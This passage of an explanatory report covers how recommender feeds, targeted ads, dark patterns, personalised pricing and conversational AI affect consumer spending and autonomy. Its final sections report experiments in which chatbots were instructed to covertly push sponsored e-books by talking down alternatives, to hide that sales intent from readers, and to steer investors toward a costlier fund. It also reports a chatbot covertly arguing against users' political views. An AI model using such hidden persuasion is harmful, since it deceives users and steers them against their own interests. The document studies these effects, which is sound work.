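The researchers again argue that retraining kept the effect going after the bonus ended, because the software had learned how to keep people awake from their reactions to clips that told them to sleep. People did not watch more live broadcasts on the same app, which are not ranked by the short-video system. This supports the researchers' explanation, since live viewing might also have risen if the clips had simply given people a habit of staying up with their phones.

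Luo and colleagues measured viewing, so the experiment does not show that anyone bought more. Longer sessions give the platform more chances to sell, but the mix of videos also changed, with fashion taking up a slightly smaller share of the feed and beauty a slightly larger one. The mechanism does carry over to shopping. A platform that asked popular influencers to tell young people to buy fewer clothes could end up learning which young people will watch those influencers, and then show them more of the influencers' other videos, including ones that sell clothes.

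### The case for recommendations

Not every purchase that follows a recommendation is a loss of control, since people also choose badly without help. In the headphone trial, the typical participant chose the tenth product on the list when the order was random and the fifth when the consumer-focused software had arranged it. Participants also found rankings that reflected their preferences easier to use and less frustrating.

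Simpler aids, such as average star ratings, cannot always replace this kind of help. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025) ran a large online experiment on when ratings help consumers. Ratings steered people to the better product when everyone agreed on which it was, but brought no overall improvement when tastes differed. If half of drinkers love a smoky whisky and the other half hate it, its three-star average helps neither group. A newer version, *Beyond the Stars* (2026), also reports that in such markets average ratings shift the gains towards whichever type of consumer the early ratings favoured. Participants did better when they saw ratings from people with similar tastes or received algorithmic recommendations.

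The best evidence from a real shop comes from *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024), which reports a large randomised experiment at an online retailer. Aridor and colleagues identify the retailer as Wayfair, which sells furniture and household goods. Some customers saw a personalised ranking and others saw a ranking based on bestsellers. Those with the personalised ranking searched more and bought more. They may have kept looking because what they found was worth looking at, although one might expect a good recommender to shorten the search.

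More searching and more buying could mean that customers were better off or that the retailer had learned to exploit them. To distinguish between these, Donnelly and colleagues built a statistical model of how customers search and how the retailer ranks products, then used the data to infer the retailer's ranking goals. They found that the retailer gave some weight to profit. Even so, they estimate that personalisation substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have paid for their purchases and what they did pay. Their explanation is that a retailer that serves its customers well keeps them and earns more over time.

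This is good evidence against the claim that a profit motive must make a recommender work against its users' interests, but it has limits. Personalisation did better than a list of bestsellers, which is a crude alternative, and customers might have gained more from a ranking that ignored profit. The estimate of surplus also treats people's searches and purchases as evidence of what they value. If a recommendation raises what someone is willing to pay, as the stars did for songs, this method could count persuasion as a benefit. Finally, the result comes from one retailer with an interest in keeping its customers, so it can't be assumed to apply to a seller that expects to see each buyer only once.

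### How many sales do targeted ads cause?

Advertisers often overestimate what their ads achieve, because the software shows the ads to people who were already likely to buy. In the earlier auction example, the jacket ad won partly because the user had an estimated 5% chance of buying the jacket, but most of that chance may exist without the ad. Suppose 1,000 similar users see the ad and 52 buy the jacket, but 50 of them would have bought it anyway. The advertiser's records would show 52 sales to people who saw the ad, even though the ad caused only two of them.

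The way to measure how much an ad changes what people buy is to withhold it from a random group and compare purchases. But telling a purchase rate of 5.2% from one of 5.0% takes about 190,000 people in each group, if the advertiser wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The review *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) reports that many effects of ads are small and that measuring them takes surprisingly large samples. Its best-known example is eBay, which believed that its ads on Google brought in extra sales. eBay stopped the ads in some cities and continued them in others, and found that many of the people who clicked on them would have come to eBay anyway.

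An ad with a small effect can still be profitable. Two extra jackets sold at $140 each bring in 28 cents for each of the 1,000 people who saw the ad, and the ad may have cost much less than that per person. But the two buyers may not have spent more overall, since they may have bought the jacket instead of another company's coat. Hayek made this point about rival sellers, and experiments run by a single advertiser cannot settle it.

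Researchers have used ad blockers to study people's total spending, with conflicting results. *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2022) summarises two studies from 2020. Todri found that people spent less after installing a blocker, especially on brands that were new to them. But the blockers weren't randomly assigned, and people may install one when they are trying to cut back. Frik and colleagues ran an experiment and found almost no effect on what people paid or how satisfied they were, but their participants used laboratory computers, where the ads were not based on past browsing. It remains uncertain how much targeted ads raise total spending.

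### Are the advertised products a good buy?

An ad can lead to a worse purchase without changing how much a person spends in total. To test for this, Schnadower Mustri and colleagues compared advertised products with what people could have found by searching. They asked 487 people to browse websites on their own computers and send in links to the products in the ads they saw. The researchers then looked for competing products in unpaid search results. Some days later, each participant assessed products from their own ads, the competing products and some random ones.

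People were more interested in buying the advertised products than the random ones, but on average they found no product type very relevant. The ads were more likely than the search results to come from low-quality sellers, and identical products cost more in the ads. Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2023) found the same when they repeated the study with 493 people for an expanded version of *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*. In *Discussion "Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare"*, Jiang puts the average price gap between ads and search results at 8.5% in the original study and 25% in the repeat. At those averages, a competitor to a $140 jacket in an ad would have cost about $129 in the original study's search results and $112 in the repeat's.

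The repeat study also weakens the usual argument that targeting saves people time. The advertised products seemed more relevant than random ones because participants had often searched for them already, so the ads did not save them much searching.

The same data are evidence that targeted ads have some value to shoppers. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues estimated that the random products gave the lowest consumer surplus, and that the search results were only slightly better than the ads after adjusting for seller quality. The ads also featured more small and unfamiliar sellers, who have trouble appearing in search results that large companies dominate. Some shoppers may be glad to pay a little more for something they would not otherwise have found.

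Participants in these studies only said what they would consider buying, without making any purchases. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues also warn, in slides for a 2024 conference, that results for display ads in a desktop browser may not extend to social media, mobile phones or Amazon. The jacket clip appeared in a feed on a phone, so the price gap there could be larger, smaller or absent.

### Facebook without ads

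The longest experiment on social media ads suggests a more reassuring answer. For nine years, Facebook kept ads out of the news feeds of a random group of users, 0.5% of the total according to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) compared how much users with and without ads valued Facebook. They offered 53,083 users money to deactivate their accounts and designed the choices so that answering honestly was in users' financial interest. If ads made Facebook much worse, people who saw them should have accepted less money to leave.

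In a 2024 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no significant difference between Facebook users who saw ads and those who didn't in how much money they wanted to give up the site for a month. The typical user wanted $31.95, and the experiment could have detected a difference of $3.18. They conclude that either the ads bother people very little or the annoyance is offset by benefits, such as finding things they want to buy. They disclose that five of the seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the research. An independent repeat would therefore be useful, though few outsiders could run one.

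The experiment's size and length make it good evidence that ads do not spoil Facebook for a typical user, but much weaker evidence about what people buy. A man who overpays for a jacket will value Facebook less only if he notices and blames Facebook. Otherwise the loss shows up in his bank balance, which the researchers did not measure. The comparison also uses the median user, so it could miss heavy losses among a minority who buy often or can least afford them.

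## How do dark patterns, timed nudges and personalised prices raise spending?

After a feed or an ad brings a shopper to a product, the pages that follow can still change how much the shopper spends. Suppose that when the man tapped on the waxed jacket, its page showed a ten-minute countdown and a warning that only two were left. The seller had already ticked a box that added a $12 bottle of waterproofing spray. The last screen added a $9 handling fee and offered to split the bill into four payments.

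These techniques raise spending in different ways. A false warning that stock is low misleads shoppers. A pre-ticked box or a six-screen cancellation process works when shoppers run out of attention or energy. Instalments appeal to impatience, since shoppers get the product now and pay most of the cost later. Some designs combine these effects. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription, for example, may both hide the price and exploit people's tendency to put off cancelling. Knowing the facts would protect shoppers from the false stock warning, but they could understand the instalments perfectly and still find them tempting.

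### Clocks, stock warnings and extras

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) measured how common such designs are on 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites. The researchers used a program that visited about 53,000 product pages, put goods in the cart, went to the checkout and recorded the text along the way. Software grouped similar phrases, and the researchers checked the groups by hand. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those studied, and the more popular sites were more likely to have them.

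Warnings of low stock were the most common (632 cases), followed by countdown timers (393) and messages about what other shoppers were doing (313). The researchers checked the timers every four hours for five days. About 40% of the timers (157) were false, because either the timer restarted with the same offer or the offer was still available after the timer ran out.

Preselected extras were much rarer in the crawl. One florist added a $3.99 greeting card to orders, and an electronics shop added insurance to laptops. These extras work because people tend to leave defaults alone, and shoppers must notice an extra to remove it. The designer may not have planned this, since complex app development can produce manipulative screens by accident, as Dickinson (2026) points out in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*.

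The 11% figure is a minimum, because the software read only text and visited only some pages. The OECD's *Dark patterns are on the rise* (2024) reports that an international review by consumer authorities found at least one possible dark pattern on over 76% of the sites it examined, and several on nearly 67%. The review used different categories and also covered apps, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much more common dark patterns became over the five years between them.

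### Fees that appear at the end

With drip pricing, a seller shows a low price first and adds fees later. StubHub, a resale site for event tickets, tested this on real purchases in August 2015. For about ten days, half its American visitors saw prices that included its fee of about 15%, and the other half saw the fee only at checkout. In *Price Salience and Product Choice*, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the behaviour of several million users and found that those who saw the fee late were 14% more likely to buy and spent about 21% more.

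The two percentages together imply that the average purchase was about 6% more expensive (1.21 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 1.06). Someone willing to spend $100 on a concert would choose a $100 ticket if the price included the fee, but if the fee is hidden, they may choose a ticket listed at $100 and then face a bill of $115. To stay within $100, they would have to go back and find one listed at about $87. More people did go back when the fee came late, but others paid, perhaps because they had grown attached to the seat or did not want to start again. The 6% probably understates how far individuals traded up, because the late fee also drew in hesitant buyers, who tend to choose cheaper seats. Experienced users were also affected, though less often.

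Hiding a fee until checkout doesn't always raise sales. A large German cinema hid its surcharge for 3D films from some of its 34,000 online customers until checkout. More of them began a purchase, but more also gave up when they saw the total, so sales were the same. This may be because filmgoers usually have one film in mind, while StubHub users compare many seats and have to redo the comparison once the fee appears. Neither study tracked what people spent elsewhere.

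Optional extras can mislead in a similar way. Six studies in *Consumer Reactions to Drip Pricing* found that when sellers revealed the extras gradually, people were more likely to start with the option that had the lower base price. That option often cost more than the alternative once they had added the extras they wanted.

### Making refusal hard work

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested whether more people accept an offer when refusing it takes more effort. At the end of a survey, they told American adults that they had been signed up for a data-protection plan with a monthly fee after a free trial. Nobody was charged. In slides for California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) reports that 11% accepted when the screen offered a plain choice. A mild version, which recommended accepting and replaced "decline" with "other options", raised this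 to 26%. An aggressive version added screens of text with ten-second waits and a final request to reconsider, and 42% accepted. About a tenth of the people shown the aggressive version quit the survey, and counting them as refusals lowers the figure to 37%.

The aggressive dark pattern made people angry, but the mild one more than doubled sign-ups without any clear backlash. People rated how free they had felt to refuse at 6.2 for the plain version and 5.8 for the mild one, on a scale where 7 meant perfectly free. People's sense that they were free to refuse is therefore weak evidence that the choice was their own.

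In a second experiment, with 3,777 people, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked especially well, but telling people to act now did not raise sign-ups. The popularity of countdowns is therefore weak evidence that they work, although they may work better for selling jackets than data protection. One trick question was "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" A third of people answered yes, and half of those did not realise that they had accepted.

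The effects also varied with education:

| Education | Accepted without dark patterns | Accepted with dark patterns | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 7.2% | 17.8% | 10.6 points |
| Some college | 16.3% | 22.2% | 5.9 points |
| Degree | 17.8% | 22.0% | 4.2 points |

People with the least schooling were the least likely to accept in either case, but the dark patterns moved them the most.

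Raising the monthly price from $8.99 to $38.99 did not significantly change the acceptance rate, which was 19.8% at the lower price and 17.3% at the higher one. Strahilevitz takes this to mean that dark patterns overwhelm the effect of price. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, suspect instead that participants did not believe they would really pay. Participants may also have expected to cancel during the free month, as nearly three-quarters said they were at least somewhat likely to.

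Zac and colleagues therefore added a payment page. They asked people in Britain to review the website of an invented investment product, then offered to sell it to them for at least £10. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,790 people in the analysis to four versions of the offer. Everyone who accepted then had to choose an amount to pay, or cancel, before learning that the product did not exist.

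| Version of the offer | Accepted | Went on to choose an amount |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Faint grey "reject" button | 70.5% | 15.1% |
| Two screens with no way to decline | 61.3% | 9.6% |
| Wording that shames people who decline | 55.4% | 11.3% |

Having to pay made most people reconsider and cut the effect of the grey button from about 22 percentage points to 7, but the button still nearly doubled the share who committed money. Shaming had a statistically weak effect on payment, and the two extra screens had no clear effect. A shop that stores card details removes this chance to reconsider, which is a reason to worry more about two-tap purchases like the jacket than about long checkouts.

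Zac and colleagues found no sign that income or education changed the effects, though older people were slightly more susceptible to some designs. *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns* (Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty, 2026) also reports that personal characteristics seldom predicted who was affected, although dark patterns consistently changed behaviour in experiments, by widely varying amounts. *The price of principles and the value of excuses* (Bogliacino, 2026) found that dark patterns made inconsistent choices about data protection 6 to 12 percentage points more likely. Sin, Harris and colleagues (2022) found that dark patterns made purchases more impulsive, but in a hypothetical shopping task.

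Repeated prompts wear people down gradually. An app can keep asking someone about its paid version until they agree. If they have a 5% chance of agreeing each time, and each answer is independent, the chance that they agree within ten requests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### Getting it now and paying later

Making a subscription hard to cancel exploits impatience as well as fatigue. Suppose a subscription costs 40 cents a day and the subscriber would pay $8 to avoid the nuisance of cancelling it. Cancelling today makes sense if the subscription would otherwise run for months. But if the subscriber counts any future cost at only 90% of its size, cancelling tomorrow and paying for one more day seems to cost 0.9 × $8.40 = $7.56, which is less than $8, so waiting looks better. The same calculation favours waiting again the next day. If the company makes cancelling as unpleasant as losing $20,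 waiting a day seems to save $1.64 instead of 44 cents, so the subscriber has even more reason to delay.

In-app currencies disguise a payment more than they delay it. Suppose a game sells a hat for 600 gems, and gems come in packs of 500 for $5. A player who wants the hat has to buy two packs, paying $10 for a $6 hat. The player sees no dollar price while choosing the hat. The 400 leftover gems are useless without another purchase, so the player has a reason to return even without wanting a second hat.

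Buy Now, Pay Later lets a shopper divide a bill into instalments, often without interest. Four payments of $35 would cover the jacket, with the first due immediately. If the jacket is worth $120 to the man, he would refuse to pay $140 at once. But if he counts later payments at 70% of their size, the instalments feel like $35 + 0.7 × $105 = $108.50, and he buys it. The offer exploits his impatience, because he ends up paying $20 more than the jacket is worth to him. Deferred payment can also improve a shopper's agency. Someone who values the jacket at $160 but doesn't get paid until Friday can buy it now, and gains from the same offer.

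*The Economics of "Buy Now, Pay Later"* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at a German online retailer, in which offering this form of credit raised sales by about 20%. Some of that money could have come from other shops. In *Buy Now, Pay Later Credit*, Di Maggio, Williams and Katz (2022) used Americans' transaction records and the gradual spread of the service across retailers to study its effect on total spending. They found that access raised both total spending and the share that went to retail, even among people who probably had enough cash, so the service did more than help people wait for payday. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's because shops did not adopt the service at random, and it can't show how many of the extra purchases people regretted.

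### Does it help to personalise the nudge?

A countdown that everyone sees is an ordinary nudge, or a dark pattern if it is false. Software might turn it into what Karen Yeung calls a hypernudge by showing the clock only to people who have hurried before, sending others a message about what their friends bought, and timing both for when each person is most likely to pay. It would then learn from every response. In their review of earlier work, Zac and colleagues report the legal scholar Ryan Calo's argument that companies can use such systems to create weaknesses as well as exploit them. The OECD says more cautiously that companies may increasingly be able to exploit individual biases through personalised advertising and pricing.

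Personalising a nudge adds to its effect only if people respond differently and the seller can tell them apart. Suppose a countdown clock raises the chance of buying by 3 percentage points for half of shoppers and lowers it by 1 point for the rest, whom it annoys. Showing it to everyone raises the average chance of buying by 1 point, while showing it only to the first half raises the average across all shoppers by 1.5. Schaffner and colleagues found that personal characteristics rarely predict susceptibility, which suggests that age or income would be a poor guide. A platform's record of what each person did and when might be a much better guide, but the review doesn't establish this.

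Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested a simpler kind of personalisation in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook ads that matched people's levels of extraversion or openness produced up to 50% more purchases than ads that did not. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's software had chosen who saw each ad, so the groups may have differed from the start. Even if the result holds, it concerns matching a message to a personality, which is far more limited than continual adjustment.

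A preprint from July 2026, *Algorithmic Sustainability or Algorithmic Excess?*, seems to offer more direct evidence. In its first study, 412 people chose between a green product and a cheaper conventional one. Recommendations that people believed came from an AI made them more likely to choose the green product, and highly personalised wording made them feel less in control. In the second study, 286 people made repeated choices, and the effect of the recommendations faded.

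These results are weak evidence. The preprint gives no effect sizes or test statistics. The studies varied personalisation only through the wording of the message, so a "personalised" recommendation did not have to fit the person any better. People who received no recommendation had nothing to personalise, which makes the design hard to interpret. The later decline may partly be chance, because people who happen to make many green choices early on have more room to make fewer later. The green product cost more, but the studies measured which product people chose, not how much they spent in total.

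*The Algorithmic Preference Drift* (Murillo Lopez, 2026) describes a registered trial planned in Aguascalientes, Mexico, in which participants would use one of three versions of an experimental digital wallet. One leaves all budgeting to the user, another sends personalised prompts based on past transactions, and the third automates budgets and some purchases. Researchers would measure changes in what people buy, their sense of control and how well they remember prices, and would ask about regret a day after purchases. Midway through, the price of essential goods would rise by 20%, and at the end everyone would return to the manual version so that researchers could see whether any dependence remains.

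The trial's registered end date is 23 December 2026, so its results are still to come. The registration gives the trial's size as 2,400 users in the summary but 300 students in the design. The trial compares personalised prompts with no prompts, so if spending changes, it won't be clear whether personalisation caused the change or any prompt would have.

### Charging each person a different price

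Personalised pricing uses data about people to charge them different prices for the same item. Suppose a coat costs a shop $60, and Ana would pay up to $110 for it and Ben up to $90. If the shop has to set a single price, it does best at $90, because both buy and it makes $60. At $110, only Ana would buy and it would make $50. If the shop can tell them apart, it charges Ana $110 and Ben $90 and makes $80, and Ana pays $20 more than she would have at the single price.

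Now suppose Ana would pay $150. With a single price, the shop would charge $150, make a $90 profit from her and leave Ben without a coat. Personalised pricing lets Ben buy one for $90, and Ana is no worse off. So personalised pricing can let more people buy, as well as raise what some people pay. In both cases the shop takes the whole gain, but only because it knows exactly what each person would pay and neither can buy the coat elsewhere.

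In January 2025, the FTC published early findings from documents supplied by companies that sell pricing tools. The findings showed that retailers could use a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned carts to tailor prices and offers. The FTC did not measure how often shops charge people different prices, and its examples were hypothetical. In one example, a shop identifies a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. Each thermometer could still cost everyone the same, so this is closer to the income-based ranking in the headphone trial than to personalised pricing.

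Companies can charge shoppers different prices without using personal data. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative reported on a test in which 437 volunteers checked grocery prices on the delivery service Instacart. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price at the same shop at the same time, and some prices were up to 23% higher than others. Instacart said these were randomised tests that did not use personal data, and it ended them later that month. In a random test, chance decides who pays more, but the company learns how shoppers in general respond to a price, which could help it to personalise prices later.

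Demand-based prices also differ from personalised ones because they depend on how many people want something, not on who is buying. After fans complained about Oasis ticket prices, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority investigated Ticketmaster and said in 2025 that it had found no evidence that an algorithm adjusted the prices in real time. Ticketmaster had released some standing tickets at a lower price and, once those sold out, offered the rest at a much higher one. Many fans had queued without knowing this and had to decide quickly whether to pay more than they expected. Everyone who reached the front of the queue at the same moment faced the same prices, so the regulator's concern was what Ticketmaster had told fans.

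If Ana sees a price of $110, knows that others may pay less and decides that the coat is worth it, her autonomy is intact. If she objects that Ben paid $90 for the same coat, her complaint is about fairness. It becomes a complaint about autonomy if she takes $110 for the going rate and judges the coat's quality by it, because the price then misleads her, much as the false star ratings misled people about songs. The threat is greater if the shop raises the price when its software predicts that she will be too tired to compare prices, or uses recommendations to raise the most she is willing to pay and then charges her that amount. If the item is a medicine that she can't get elsewhere, she may understand the price perfectly but lose agency because she has no practical way to refuse it.

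## What changes when a conversational AI does the selling?

A chatbot can answer a shopper's questions, unlike a countdown clock that hurries them to buy. Suppose the man with the waxed jacket had never seen the clip and had instead asked a chatbot what to wear for a wet walking weekend. The chatbot could ask how often he hikes and what he already owns, pick out three jackets and explain why the waxed one suits him. It could tell him that his old raincoat would do, or leave that out. The same software would find out what he needs, choose the products and give him reasons to buy one.

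Shoppers on a search page can scroll past the sponsored results or install an ad blocker, as Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In a chat, the paid part of a recommendation may be only a warmer adjective or a missing caveat, which an ad blocker can't remove. In an early experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner and colleagues (2024) used a shopping assistant that subtly favoured one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. They expected conversational suggestions to replace paid rankings as a way of making money from shoppers.

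### Ads and checkout in today's assistants

ChatGPT, the largest assistant, now carries ads, but OpenAI promises to keep them out of its answers. The company began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called them a "last resort". By late October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, over 100,000 advertisers had used the system, ads were available in 89 countries, and 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

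In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers and are always labeled and kept separate from them. It also promises that advertisers see totals, such as the number of clicks, but not anyone's chats. Only people on the free plan and the cheap "Go" plan see ads, and free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. When the test began, OpenAI excluded users it believed to be under 18 and kept ads away from health and politics.

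The separation works in only one direction, because the conversation still shapes the ads. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the chat, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs the ad auction. Someone who has told ChatGPT about a lonely winter might get honest advice about raincoats, followed by a well-chosen ad for a jacket. Unlike the man with his feed, they can ask why they are seeing the ad.

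Some assistants have also let shoppers pay within the chat, as OpenAI's Instant Checkout did in ChatGPT (Modern Retail, 2025). Like two-tap checkout, this leaves shoppers less time to reconsider. Salvi and colleagues note that Google has put ads in its AI search summaries, and that Amazon, Walmart and eBay have built shopping assistants. OpenAI's promise does not bind those retailers, which have a direct interest in what their assistants recommend.

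### The e-book experiment

Salvi and colleagues tested what happens when the sales pitch is part of the answer. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, with an average price of $7.40. Software secretly designated a random fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored. The researchers assigned people at random to one of five versions of the shop:

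- **Search placement:** an ordinary search page put two unlabelled sponsored books at the top of every ten results.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot offered five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and described them all neutrally.
- **Persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to talk people into choosing the sponsored book.
- **Persuasion with disclosure:** the chatbot had the same instructions, but people read a warning that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
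- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the system had favoured any books, and if so which ones. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing. People then chose between keeping their book and taking $1. Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

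| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with disclosure | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

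Moving from a search page to a chat raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by only 4.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. More than half of the people who chose a sponsored book in the persuasion version would probably have chosen something else if the chatbot had described every book neutrally. The researchers used models from five companies and found no significant differences between them.

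The warning and label lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people took the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. Warnings have had mixed effects in other kinds of chat. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent weakened political persuasion, while *Just the Facts* (2026) found no detectable effect on persuasion about conspiracy theories.

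The chatbots praised the sponsored books and talked down the others. In the persuasion version, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average and much more likely to link the book to the reader's tastes. Other books were 55 percentage points more likely to come with a caveat and 42 points more likely to get a perfunctory description. Outright false claims were rare. Caveats about the alternatives predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise. But the models chose their own tactics, so readers who were already easy to persuade may have prompted more of them.

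Chatbots were less persuasive when they hid their intent to sell. To avoid notice, they described the unsponsored books more fully and made fewer personal appeals, and the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by about 20 points. That share was still nearly 14 points higher than with neutral chat, and only 14.6% of the people who received the hidden pitch reported noticing any bias.

### Whose choice was the book?

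When the researchers first offered the dollar, between 30% and 39% of people in each version kept their book, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. The result suggests that persuaded readers valued their books about as much as other readers did. But around two-thirds of people gave up their book for a dollar, when the average price was over $7. Most of them can't have wanted it much, and people who hardly care what they get are easier to steer. With about 400 people in each version, the comparison could also have missed a difference of several percentage points.

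The random sponsorship helps explain why readers were no less happy with the promoted books. The software found the five books that best fitted a request and sponsored one at random, so on average the sponsored book suited the reader as well as the others did. A real advertiser might do less harm by promoting only products that suit the buyer, or more by promoting whatever has the highest margin.

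Because the sponsored book was picked at random, the chatbot would have argued just as warmly for any of the five, so its enthusiasm was no evidence of which was best. Readers who took it as evidence were in the same position as the people who paid more for songs because of random star ratings. On Enoch's account, these readers' autonomy fell short, because any good explanation of what they chose has to mention the sponsor. The loss is small when the item is a cheap novel that the reader may well enjoy.

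The second offer of the dollar was close to a real-life version of Christman's test, since people learned how their preference had come about and could then reconsider it. In the persuasion versions, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, so most people stood by their choice. Some of them may still have objected, because a person can resent the chatbot's methods and prefer the book to a dollar.

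People who had seen the warning and labels changed their minds about as often as those who had not. If the warning had fully informed them, the later explanation should have made less difference. This counts against the view that manipulation has to be hidden, because the sponsorship was disclosed and many people still did not seem to take it into account.

### When the promoted product is worse

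The e-book experiment can't show whether people ended up worse off, because nobody knows which book was best for each reader. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave people a choice with a right answer in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A charged 2 units per contribution and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

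For someone investing 100 units each time, fund A leaves 89.2 units of each contribution after fees (98 × 0.91), and fund B leaves 91.2 (94 × 0.97). Both amounts then rise or fall in proportion to the same index, so fund B is better whatever the market does. For someone investing 45 units each time, fund A is better because it leaves 39.1 units and fund B leaves 37.8.

In one experiment, 64% of people chose the better of two funds without advice. This rose to 87% when a chatbot was told to promote the better fund and fell to 34% when it was told to promote the worse one. Human advisers who earned a commission also swayed people, but less, and the corresponding figures were 80% and 49%. When the researchers asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so the chatbot could have helped nearly everyone, and the harm came from its instructions.

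Other participants learned that their bank had supplied the chatbot and would earn a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. This made no significant difference. But Greubel and colleagues did not tell them which fund would earn the bank the bonus, so even suspicious participants could not know which recommendation to distrust.

A chatbot may also raise spending without being told to sell anything. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. One group used ordinary online search, and the others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. According to their ProMarket article, all three chatbot groups spent more than the search group. The increase was largest with the instructed version of ChatGPT, at over €1, or about 7% of the budget.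 The items people bought had similar Amazon ratings in every group.

When someone was looking for a black T-shirt, the customised chatbot suggested "something that feels a little more premium". The ordinary chatbots had no such instructions, but they tended to recommend well-known brands, whereas Amazon's search favours bestsellers. A promise to keep ads out of answers would not prevent this tendency. People who used the chatbots trusted them less and found the task harder than people who used search, so their higher spending did not come from greater trust or enjoyment.

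The four groups, drawn from 265 people, are small, and star ratings are a rough measure of quality. A T-shirt that lasts twice as long as a cheaper one might have the same rating, and paying another euro for it would then be sensible.

### What real conversations show

These experiments record what people chose, but in artificial shops. Records of real chats avoid that artificiality but don't show what people chose. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 conversations from 2023 to 2025 in which someone wanted help with a purchase, most often a place to stay. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them. It never advised anyone to postpone or give up the purchase, which matters for someone like the man who already owned a working raincoat.

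No user said afterwards that they had bought anything, but 49 of the 67 never sent another message about the purchase. They may have bought what the assistant suggested, bought something else or lost interest. The sample shows that assistants readily give buying advice, but not how often people follow it. Tannenbaum's company helps brands appear in AI answers, and a single AI assistant classified the conversations without human checks.

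Tannenbaum cites a July 2026 survey in which 57.5% of American adults who use AI said they had bought something because of a chatbot's recommendation. The same share said a chatbot had put them off a purchase. A person could answer yes after a single such experience, so these figures could be this high even if chatbot advice usually has no effect.

Evidence from shops is also mixed. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* cites an estimate that only 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations involve products that people can buy. If each of 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, that would still be about 25 million conversations. Digiday quotes an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that 11.4% of visits from ChatGPT to shops end in a sale, compared with 5.3% of visits from unpaid search results. But, as with eBay's ads, many of these shoppers might have bought anyway.

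### Does the persuasion last?

A much longer experiment gives a reason to doubt that hidden persuasion slowly changes what people think. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second and third used an ordinary chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

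Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. The covert chatbot may have had few chances to argue, since people don't often bring up economic policy. But open persuasion was also more effective in the e-book experiment.

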